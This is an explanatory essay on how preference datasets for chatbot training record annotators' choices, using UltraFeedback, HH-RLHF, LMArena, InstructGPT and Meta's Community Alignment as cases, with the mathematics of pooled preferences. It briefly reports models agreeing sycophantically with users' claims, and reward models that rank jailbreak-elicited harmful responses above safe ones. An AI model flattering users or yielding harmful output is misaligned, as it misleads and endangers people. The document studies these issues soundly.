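# How the source of preference data shapes what AI models learn to prefer

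## What a preference dataset records

A preference dataset is a set of prompts (the messages a user might type), each with two or more candidate responses and a label for the one an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a crowdworker, a doctor, a visitor to a public website or another language model. Chatbot developers collect many of these labels because a language model trained only to continue internet text has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or safely, and because most people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good.

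Some preference labels come from language models, a source that is easy to overlook. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, often appears beside crowd-sourced ones, but its labels came from OpenAI's GPT-4. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such AI feedback as a common format of preference data and warns that it may inherit the judging model's biases.

A chatbot's source data are the preference dataset used to train it, including who labelled the dataset, which prompts and responses they labelled, and what instructions they were given. Some developers want data that cover ordinary use, while others recruit annotators from chosen countries or professions, or collect labels for one task. It is an open question whether models trained on different source data learn different preferences and, if so, which part of the source is responsible.

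### From labels to a chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The team started from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning). Next, models from the project produced between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked them. Each ranking contains between six pairwise comparisons, for four responses, and 36, for nine. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number for a prompt and response. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning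 algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model towards higher scores. No person labels anything in this stage, so the contractors' rankings affect the fine-tuned model only through the reward model.

The link between a label and a number is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is then

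P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of one point gives 0.73 and a gap of two points 0.88. Only the gap counts. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities where they were, so a reward of 3 means nothing until one knows what other responses to the same prompt score.

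Training looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. For a pair in which the annotator preferred response w and rejected response l, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)),

averaged over the dataset. If the model puts w two points ahead, the loss on that pair is 0.13; if it puts w two points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the annotator's order.

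Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to maximize the reward minus a penalty, β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot gives response y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that earlier model. The penalty keeps the chatbot's responses close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately.

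Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). DPO replaces r(x, y) in the loss above with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) and trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. It still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption and has the same difficulties with pooled labels, described below.

Developers now repeat these stages with new preference data, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that they often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent tasks where a program can check the outcome. Preference data therefore probably matter most for tone, advice, safety and contested subjects, where no program can determine which answer is better and annotators are likely to disagree.

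### Prompts, responses and labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the probability of any one record in a preference dataset as a product of three parts:

P(prompt) × P(responses | prompt) × P(label | prompt, responses).

The prompts depend on who writes or selects them, and the responses depend on which models produce them and how developers sample from those models. Only the labels reflect the annotators' judgement, along with the instructions, and the responses limit what the labels can show. If both responses to every prompt are formal, no number of labels can show whether annotators like formality. A preference for a feature is measurable if the responses differ on that feature, and expressed if the feature predicts which response annotators chose.

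General-purpose preference data are meant to cover ordinary use. Their collectors seek a wide range of prompts and treat annotators as interchangeable. Population-specific data come from annotators whom the collectors recruited, or can separate, by country, social group or another personal attribute, so each label can be linked to a particular group. For purpose-specific data, the collectors set the standard for the labels to suit a purpose such as safety, counselling or programming, and usually narrow the prompts to match.

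General-purpose preference data also come from particular people, even though the datasets aren't designed to study them. Ouyang and colleagues report that their prompts came mainly from customers of OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI had admitted these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which skewed the group towards its networks. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by the researchers. In a small test of how much the choice of contractor mattered, the team split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. The drop is small, but every contractor had passed a screening test that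 included agreement with the researchers, so the result is weak evidence about annotators hired in other ways.

Changing the purpose of a preference dataset can change more than the instructions given to annotators. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes, the prompts, responses and labels all differ between the helpfulness and harmlessness halves. For the helpfulness half, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or for help with a task and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful response. The chosen response then became part of the conversation, so helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on and hostile ones tended to get worse. The project's first model supplied about 42,000 of the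 44,000 harmlessness comparisons but only 44,000 of the 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, and later, better-trained models supplied the rest.

Changing who gives the preferences can also change what they compare. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and let them write their own prompts. Participants' backgrounds had some significant association with the topics they raised, though every topic drew a mixed group. Each participant first rated up to four responses from different models. The highest-rated model then supplied all the later responses in that conversation, so people with different tastes went on to compare different text. If two national groups in such data chose differently, a researcher can't tell from that alone whether they judged differently or were looking at different text.

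Replacing human annotators with software raises the same difficulty. Part of the preference data for Olmo 3, a family of language models, pairs responses from a large model, Qwen3-32B, with responses from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model's response is marked as preferred without a judge comparing the two. A GPT judge labelled another part of the data, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the two parts improved performance on different tasks. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compares how they affect a generally unwanted behaviour, agreeing with whatever the user has claimed. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model did this less after training on the GPT-judged pairs alone than after training on the large-versus-small pairs alone. But the two sets of pairs also drew their responses from different models, so the comparison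 can't establish that the labelling rule caused the difference.

To isolate the annotators, an experimenter has to hold the prompts, responses and instructions fixed and have different people label the same pairs.

### Pooling annotators who disagree

The mix of annotators can determine what a reward model learns, even with everything else fixed. Suppose each prompt has one formal and one informal answer that are otherwise equally good. Annotators in group A prefer the formal answer 60% of the time, and those in group B prefer it 10% of the time. If group A gives 70% of the labels, the formal answer wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45 of the comparisons. The average loss is lowest where σ(reward difference) equals that rate, so the formal answer's reward is log(0.45 / 0.55), or about −0.20, relative to the informal one. A chatbot trained on this reward moves towards informal answers.

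When group A supplies 80% of the labels, the pooled rate is 0.50 and the reward difference is zero. When it supplies 90%, the rate is 0.55 and the difference is about +0.20, so the chatbot becomes more formal even though nobody in either group has changed their mind.

The pooled figure also differs from the average of the groups' preferences. A reward model fitted to group A alone would give the formal answer log(0.6 / 0.4) = +0.41, and one fitted to group B alone would give it log(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.20. The last column below averages these two numbers, weighted by each group's share of the labels.

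| Share of labels from group A | Pooled rate for the formal answer | Pooled reward difference | Average of the groups' reward differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.45 | −0.20 | −0.38 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 82% | 0.51 | +0.04 | −0.06 |
| 90% | 0.55 | +0.20 | +0.15 |

At 82%, the two measures rank the answers differently because σ is S-shaped. A fall from 10% to 1% takes a much larger change in reward than a fall from 60% to 51%, although both move the rate by nine points. Group B's strong dislike therefore counts for more in the average of rewards than in the pooled rate. *PEBS* (2026), which deals with annotators who use a rating scale differently, makes the related criticism that the standard loss drops the annotator's identity and the resulting fit matches no individual annotator.

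More labels of the same kind wouldn't help. In a hypothetical second population, 40% of annotators prefer the formal answer 99% of the time and the other 60% prefer it 9% of the time. The pooled rate is again 0.45, so the data look the same as in the table's first row, but the average reward difference is +0.45 instead of −0.38. No algorithm that receives only the pooled comparisons can tell the two populations apart.

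*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which instruction they had. It proves that when there is hidden context, no algorithm can recover the ranking by average utility in every case, even with unlimited comparisons. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that this can happen with just two annotators and two responses, even if each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and that the error in the estimated average can be arbitrarily large.

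The standard method recovers the order given by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. With only two responses, that frequency is the pooled rate. With three or more, it also depends on which responses each one is compared with, so the second part of the dataset gets mixed up with the third. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of annotators. One group's rewards for responses 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4. Response 2 has the highest average, 5 against 4.5 for response 1 and 4 for response 3. In pooled comparisons, though, responses 1 and 2 nearly tie, and response 1 beats response 3 more often than response 2 does (57% against 52%). If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally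 common, DPO favours response 2. At 4%, it favours response 1, even though no annotator's preferences have changed.

Shirali and colleagues found the same effect when they applied this calculation to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answer options as responses and political leaning as the group. Changing how often each option appeared could reorder the options in 306 questions and change the top choice in 136. These are survey options with estimated rewards, so the share could well be different for chatbot responses.

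Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the annotators' differences act like the same kind of random noise on every response. The two rankings can differ when annotators disagree more about some responses than others, such as when one group strongly dislikes formality and the other hardly cares.

Whether the average of rewards is the right target is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in its favour, a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Pooling the customers' preferences would leave the grant out, which would benefit the majority slightly and greatly harm the few who need it. Averaging rewards would keep it in, because an average reflects how strongly people feel. They also point out that this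 sensitivity could be dangerous if it means catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences. Shirali and colleagues use the average in their mathematics but call the choice of how to combine people's rewards a social and policy question. That seems right, since the labels in the formality example don't determine how much group B's strength of feeling should count.

A developer can at least detect that a hidden difference exists. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range suggests that something outside the text is affecting the labels. They summarise this with r², the share of the variation in scores that the text accounts for. On HH-RLHF, one version of the method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half,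 but 0.53 for the two combined. A second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave a lower r² for the combined data, but their values differ so much that r² is only useful for comparing datasets under the same version.

The same experiment tested ordinary reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful output. The model trained on the helpfulness half of the data scored the harmful response above the safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts. With the second version of the method, ranking responses by the low end of their range of scores reduced the rate for the combined data to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without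 that ranking rule, the second version did worse than the ordinary model, at 32.1%, so the improvement came from penalizing responses on which the labels conflict.

A dataset has to record more than anonymous pairs to show which annotators disagree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings, but their loss breaks each one into pairs. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each annotator takes to choose and estimating the average reward from that. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which two labels came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. PRISM provides this information because Kirk and colleagues linked every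 rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a profile of the participant.

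## General-purpose data: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and LMArena

Few general-purpose datasets let researchers connect a label to a profile of the person who gave it, as PRISM does. UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and LMArena, which are among the best known, do not, but their labels still come from quite specific sources. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, a fairly small group of American crowdworkers labelled HH-RLHF, and visitors to LMArena's website provide its labels.

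### The making of UltraFeedback

In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) set out to give developers of open models a large, varied preference dataset, because most of them couldn't afford human annotation on that scale. They took 63,967 prompts from six public collections. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, which contains conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Another 10,000 each came from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, where language models had written or rewritten the prompts. The remaining 24,000 or so came from FLAN, a compilation of older language-processing tasks, and from two sets of questions that test truthfulness. Many of UltraFeedback's prompts therefore come from academic tests or language models rather than ordinary use.

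The mix of tasks is also uneven. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts and found that 49% sought information, 13% concerned coding, 6% creative writing and 4% personal or practical advice. Nearly all were in English. By contrast, 46% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from OpenAI's customers asked the model to generate text, and 12% were open questions. The categories differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but both sets of prompts were meant to be general. Cui and colleagues also left out multi-turn conversations and didn't deliberately include prompts about safety.

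For each prompt, UltraFeedback collected responses from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, made up of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and 14 open models. It included several sizes of the same model family on purpose, because if all the good answers came from one family, a reward model could learn to recognise that family's style instead of quality. It also gave the models varying extra instructions, such as to use words like "probably" when unsure or to end with a percentage for their confidence. This makes preferences about expressed confidence easier to measure than if every model had answered in its usual way.

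GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- instruction-following, or whether the response does what the prompt asked;
- truthfulness, or whether its claims are correct;
- honesty, or whether it admits what it doesn't know;
- helpfulness, or whether it is useful to the person asking.

For each aspect, GPT-4 received all four responses at once, along with a written description of what each score meant, and had to give a reason for its scores. The team averaged the four scores and treated the response with the higher average as preferred. For example, response A might score 5 for instruction-following, 3 for truthfulness, 4 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, while response B scores 4, 5, 5 and 4. B would win by 4.5 to 4.25, although anyone who cared only about helpfulness would choose A. The researchers, not GPT-4, chose to weight the four aspects equally.

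GPT-4 also gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10, in a separate request that left out the other three responses. When Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on these overall scores instead of the averages, its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.0% on WebGPT, a set of human-labelled comparisons, but stayed about the same on three other sets. The annotator and the responses were the same, so the difference came from how the team asked for the scores.

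Four responses make six possible pairs, which would give about 384,000 pairs for the whole dataset. UltraFeedback has 340,025, presumably because many of the others were ties. The size of GPT-4's preference matters as well as its direction, since the team's reward model uses the loss

loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l) − m),

where m is the gap between the two responses' scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the reward model already puts the preferred response two points ahead, the loss is 0.13 when m is close to 0 and 0.31 when m is 1. Training therefore pushes hardest on the pairs that GPT-4 scored furthest apart.

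### Whose preferences UltraFeedback's labels represent

UltraFeedback's labels record GPT-4's judgements under standards that the research team wrote. The dataset is often described as crowd-sourced, but nothing in the paper supports that. Cui and colleagues' comparison of datasets lists UltraFeedback's annotator as "AI", alongside five preference datasets with human annotators. Human preferences influence the labels only indirectly, through the human feedback OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and OpenAI has published little about the people who gave it. UltraFeedback therefore represents the views of a country, a profession or the public only where GPT-4 happens to agree with them.

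The evidence on that agreement is limited. Cui and colleagues asked three university students to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs or declare a tie. Only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with a given student 59.7% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random answers. The students agreed with one another slightly less often, between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. GPT-4 matched the majority of the three in 68.6% of cases, which the team took as a sign that it reflects people's collective preferences. The results do suggest that GPT-4's judgments are no more eccentric than a single student's, but three students are a very small group, and the paper doesn't describe them further.

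A second comparison is more revealing because it kept the responses fixed and changed the judge. GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet (a model from Anthropic) and the students each judged the same 266 pairs, which set chatbots the team had built with UltraFeedback against rival chatbots. On average, the students preferred the team's chatbots 64.3% of the time, GPT-4 67.3% and Claude 76.1%. The averages for the students and GPT-4 are close partly because their differences on individual prompt sets offset each other. On prompts from UltraChat, the students chose the team's chatbots only 46.3% of the time, against 61.0% for GPT-4 and 73.5% for Claude, while on prompts from Evol-Instruct the students chose them more often than GPT-4 did (68.1% against 57.1%). Each set supplied at most 100 pairs, so these gaps are imprecise, but they are large enough to suggest that feedback from Claude would have produced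 a noticeably different dataset, and that an average agreement rate can hide disagreements in opposite directions.

GPT-4 also rated its own answers, as it was one of the 17 models in the pool. The GPT models scored best on all four aspects. Their answers may well have been better, given the competition at the time, but the design can't separate better answers from a bias towards a familiar style. GPT-4 didn't always rate its own answers highest. In one example in the paper, about when to take vitamin D supplements, it gave its own answer 4 for instruction-following because the answer lacked detail, and gave 5 to longer answers from two open models.

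### Rescoring the datasets with a reward model

Djuhera and colleagues audited UltraFeedback and four other datasets that developers often use for DPO. TuluDPO and ORPO are large general mixtures, and TuluDPO includes many of UltraFeedback's prompts. HelpSteer has human ratings, and Code-Preference-Pairs consists of programs, with deliberate bugs in the rejected versions. The team scored both responses in every pair with FsfairX, an existing reward model, and counted how often the preferred response scored higher.

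In UltraFeedback, TuluDPO, ORPO and HelpSteer, that happened in only 70–80% of pairs. An appendix gives 75%, apparently for UltraFeedback. The rate was higher in the code dataset, probably because a bug is easier to identify than a slightly worse explanation.

When GPT-4 and FsfairX disagree about a pair, either could be mistaken, or the two responses could be about equally good. Nobody relabelled the disputed pairs by hand, so the audit can't establish that 20–30% of the labels are wrong, though Djuhera and colleagues come close to concluding this when they call such pairs "misaligned". Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the true reward gap in a typical pair is 1.1 points, annotators will choose the response with the higher reward only 75% of the time, so even a perfect reward model would contradict a quarter of their labels.

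FsfairX is also less independent than the audit claims, because its developers trained it on several preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. That probably raises its agreement with UltraFeedback's labels, so a reward model trained on unrelated data might well have disagreed with them more often. Djuhera and colleagues tested a second reward model, but only on TuluDPO and ORPO, and they compared only the overall spread of score gaps. The two spreads looked similar, but the models could still have disagreed with the labels on different pairs.

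The audit also doesn't show that AI feedback is less reliable than human feedback. HelpSteer's ratings came from people, and its result fell in the same range as UltraFeedback's. Djuhera and colleagues describe the 59–68% agreement between GPT-4 and the students as close to their 75%, but the students could declare ties and FsfairX had only two options, so the figures have different chance baselines (33% and 50%).

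The audit's training experiments give better evidence that the disputed pairs matter. The team trained two models on each dataset, with and without the pairs that FsfairX disputed, and tested them on 14 benchmarks of skills such as knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Removing the disputed pairs from UltraFeedback raised the average score from 51.4 to 52.9 for a Llama model and from 58.4 to 59.0 for a Qwen model. The averages rose for the other four datasets too. But filtering wasn't reliable on its own. The Llama model scored 51.7 when trained on a mixture of all five datasets filtered only this way, below the 54.0 it scored with unfiltered TuluDPO. For its best mixture, UltraMix, the team also selected for prompt quality and a balance of tasks, and the score reached 56.0 with 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO.

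These benchmarks mostly have right answers, so they can't show how filtering affects preferences that people legitimately differ on. Suppose 30% of annotators like informal answers and the reward model has learned the majority's preference for formal ones. The filter would then discard most of the minority's labels as mistakes, and a mathematics test would show no loss. For data about tone or contested subjects, it would be safer to have people from several groups relabel a sample of the disputed pairs before deleting them.

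### HH-RLHF and its crowdworkers

HH-RLHF does contain human choices. The public version has 169,352 comparisons, including the test set. Anthropic recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later through the freelancing site Upwork. The usual annotator count is 115, but the same number of people answered a demographic survey in a related Anthropic project on provoking harmful output, so it may not include everyone who labelled HH-RLHF.

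The number of crowdworkers is a poor guide to whose judgement dominates HH-RLHF. Anthropic's paper on the dataset reports that at one stage about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed these prolific workers and kept the ones whose conversations were the most varied and sophisticated. They didn't select for agreement with their own labels, which matched the crowdworkers' only about 63% of the time.

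The instructions also let workers mostly decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. One worker might count a blunt correction as helpful, while another might prefer reassurance. Because so few people did most of the labelling, one or two workers' habits could become a visible pattern in the data.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether this happened, because the public records don't identify annotators, even by pseudonym. Each record contains only two versions of a conversation, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Without annotator identities, researchers can't apply the approximate correction to DPO that Shirali and colleagues proposed. Demographic totals wouldn't help much either, because they can't be linked to particular choices.

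### LMArena and its visitors

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched LMArena in 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, and the site reveals the models' names after the vote. LMArena uses the votes mainly to rank models, but it has also released some votes with their conversations, which developers can use as preference data for training.

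LMArena doesn't tell visitors what should count as a better answer. One person may check whether code runs, while another rewards a friendly tone or wants to see which model will write something rude. Movva and colleagues found, for example, that voters tend to vote against refusals. Visitors judge answers to their own prompts, so preferences about code come largely from people who bring coding problems, and preferences about refusals largely from people who make provocative requests. Two visitors rarely judge the same pair of answers, so differences in taste are as hard to separate from differences in prompts as they are in PRISM.

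LMArena's voters are self-selected, since they decide whether to visit the site, what to ask and whether to vote. LMArena doesn't publish a demographic profile of its visitors. Its founders expected mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, which seems plausible because the site's main attraction is comparing models. More votes reduce random error but don't correct for this selection. If 60% of visitors prefer detailed answers and only 45% of the public do, a million votes will give a very precise estimate of 60%, which is still 15 points too high for the public.

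LMArena's responses also have a selection problem, because developers who want to rank highly can enter models tuned to do so. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released publicly. LMArena's pairs may therefore contain more crowd-pleasing text than people would see in ordinary use.

### Screening annotators for agreement

OpenAI chose its annotators much more carefully for InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained from GPT-3. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) notes that OpenAI wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful output. In a screening test, applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked model responses, and the researchers measured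 how closely these answers matched their own. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7. To pass, applicants needed about 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average grade of about 6.

Ouyang and colleagues said they couldn't legally hire by demographic group. Instead, they asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech about. That may widen the team's range of knowledge, but an applicant who knew a community well and ranked responses as its members would could still fail the screening for disagreeing with the researchers. Selecting for agreement is common. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes projects that choose as "super raters" the labellers who agree most with researchers, and reports that developers generally look for educated people with excellent English.

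The researchers continued to influence the contractors after hiring them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes an onboarding process, detailed written instructions and a shared chat room for contractors' questions. The instructions covered helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and changed during the project. Contractors were told to prioritize helpfulness when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

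Some evidence suggests that the screening made little difference. The team also hired a group of contractors without giving them the test. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened contractors did, and they agreed with each other slightly more (77% of the time, against 73%). But both groups worked for the same vendors under the same kind of instructions, and InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 at following instructions that most people would probably have preferred it. The result is therefore weaker evidence about questions on which screened and unscreened people might disagree.

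The demographic figures for InstructGPT come from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 people answered, fewer than half of the contractors. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and there were roughly as many men as women. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Later papers often quote the ethnicity figures as if they described the whole workforce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for instance, gives 52.6% Southeast Asian and 31.6% white, which correspond to ten people and six people. If there were 40 contractors, the true share of Southeast Asians could be anywhere from 25% to 78%, depending on the 21 who didn't answer. The Southeast Asian figure also probably includes the Bangladeshi respondents, because the survey had no South Asian option.

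About two years earlier, OpenAI had drawn its human feedback from a noticeably different group. The 21 labellers who answered a similar survey for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) were more likely to be white and American.

The table sets InstructGPT's comparisons beside the three datasets.

| Data | Prompts | Responses | Annotators | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 63,967 from six public collections | Four per prompt, from a pool of 17 models | GPT-4 | Score four aspects from 1 to 5 against written standards |
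| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers' own, in conversation | Two at a time, from Anthropic's models | US crowdworkers, usually given as 115, with no identities released | Choose the more helpful or more harmful response, with little definition of either |
| LMArena | Visitors' own | Two at a time, from many developers' models | Self-selected visitors with no published demographic profile | Vote for the better answer, with no criteria |
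| InstructGPT | About 33,000, mainly from OpenAI's customers | Four to nine per prompt, from OpenAI's models | About 40 screened contractors, 19 of whom answered a demographic survey | Detailed guidance on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which changed over time |

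## Community Alignment: choices from five countries

Community Alignment is a preference dataset from Meta, with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its designers worried as much about the responses as about the annotators. When people tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, some would like an answer that draws on their faith and others would prefer a secular one. If every candidate response is secular, annotators' choices can't show which they would prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this problem affects even everyday prompts, and that recruiting more varied annotators won't solve it.

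The work in the Community Alignment paper has three separate parts. First, 15,000 survey participants chose between chatbot responses that expressed different values. Next, the researchers trained models on several sets of candidate responses, using labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and no human choices. Finally, a different sample of 3,603 paid annotators labelled the Community Alignment dataset.

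### The survey and its two value dimensions

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country. Each sample matched the national population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched on race. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "What are some productivity hacks?" and "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four short responses to each. Participants read everything in their own country's language, except in India, where half read Hindi and half read English.

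Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all four responses. One was its default answer. The researchers picked the other three from a batch that the model wrote to express different values. Two represented opposite ends of a value dimension, and the third was balanced. For 70% of the prompts, that dimension was one of two that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the long-running World Values Survey. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain differences in people's answers to many questions.

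- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values stress religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values stress reason and individual autonomy, and go with more acceptance of social change.
- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values stress economic and physical security, and go with low trust and tolerance of outsiders. Self-expression values stress individual autonomy, diversity, environmental protection and a say in political and economic decisions.

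The researchers had first tested four value dimensions with about 200 people in each country, who judged prepared responses and also wrote their own. Of the four, these two dimensions separated people's preferences most clearly.

The team scored each participant on the first dimension by averaging their choices, counting secular-rational as 1, balanced as 0.5 and traditional as 0. It scored the second dimension the same way, with self-expression as 1 and survival as 0. Most people scored near the middle on both, but every country had a substantial number of people in each of the four quadrants, including people who preferred traditional and self-expression answers.

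Participants' choices barely differed between the five countries, so knowing someone's country would have helped a developer very little in predicting which of these responses they would choose. This is surprising because the same dimensions explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the prompts are responsible, since a request for productivity tips has little to do with the survey's questions about God, abortion and national pride.

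The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default response. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. The researchers had a good reason to exclude it, because the default was usually secular-rational or self-expressive itself, so participants often had two options of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. But excluding it also discards real choices. A participant who picks the default four times, the self-expression response once and the survival response once scores 0.5 without the defaults, but 0.83 if the defaults count as self-expression. When Zhang and colleagues put the defaults back in, scores in every country moved towards self-expression, though many people remained on the survival side and the traditional versus secular-rational scores stayed balanced.

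### The 41% figure

The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models from several developers and let them answer freely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response that participants had seen and judged which way it leaned. On responses that the researchers had labelled, GPT-4o's judgments matched the labels 80–91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. Each model's score was its average over all the prompts, and the team repeated the process 20 times per model.

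In English, nearly all the scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival answers. For instance, when writing an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B stressed civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi. The models date from about spring 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

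Zhang and colleagues report that the English answers align with only 41% of human preferences. They counted a person as aligned if the person scored at or above the lowest model score on both dimensions. With invented lowest scores of 0.55 for secular-rational and 0.60 for self-expression, someone scoring 0.7 and 0.9 would count as aligned, but someone scoring 0.9 and 0.5 wouldn't, because their self-expression score is too low.

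Americans chose an ordinary Llama answer 61% of the time, even with three alternatives beside it. The 41% figure leaves those choices out, so it doesn't mean that chatbots satisfy 41% of people. It can also overstate how well the models match people, because a person who scored 1 on both dimensions would count as aligned even if no model came close to that.

Random variation probably makes people look more varied than they are. Each participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if the prompts were evenly divided. Without the defaults, an average American's score on one dimension would be based on about three choices. A person who picked at random among the three remaining responses would often score far from 0.5, since the standard deviation of an average of three such choices is 0.24. The models' scores average over many more prompts, so they would cluster more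 tightly than people's scores even if the underlying variation were the same. Random variation therefore makes the 41% a rough figure, but it can't explain why the models cluster in one particular quadrant.

### Generating responses together

Preference datasets usually rely on temperature sampling, in which a model produces each candidate response independently. The temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. Even at a fairly high temperature of one, a set of four responses included at least one traditional response for only 15% of the survey prompts, averaged across models, and at least one survival response for 30%.

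Independent sampling is an inefficient way to find uncommon responses. If each response has probability p of being traditional, the chance that a set of n responses contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 4, a 15% chance corresponds to a p of about 4%. If p were the same for every prompt, a developer would need 23 responses per prompt to raise the chance to 60%, and few annotators would read that many. Raising the temperature did not reliably help either, because a model can vary its wording a lot without changing the values it expresses.

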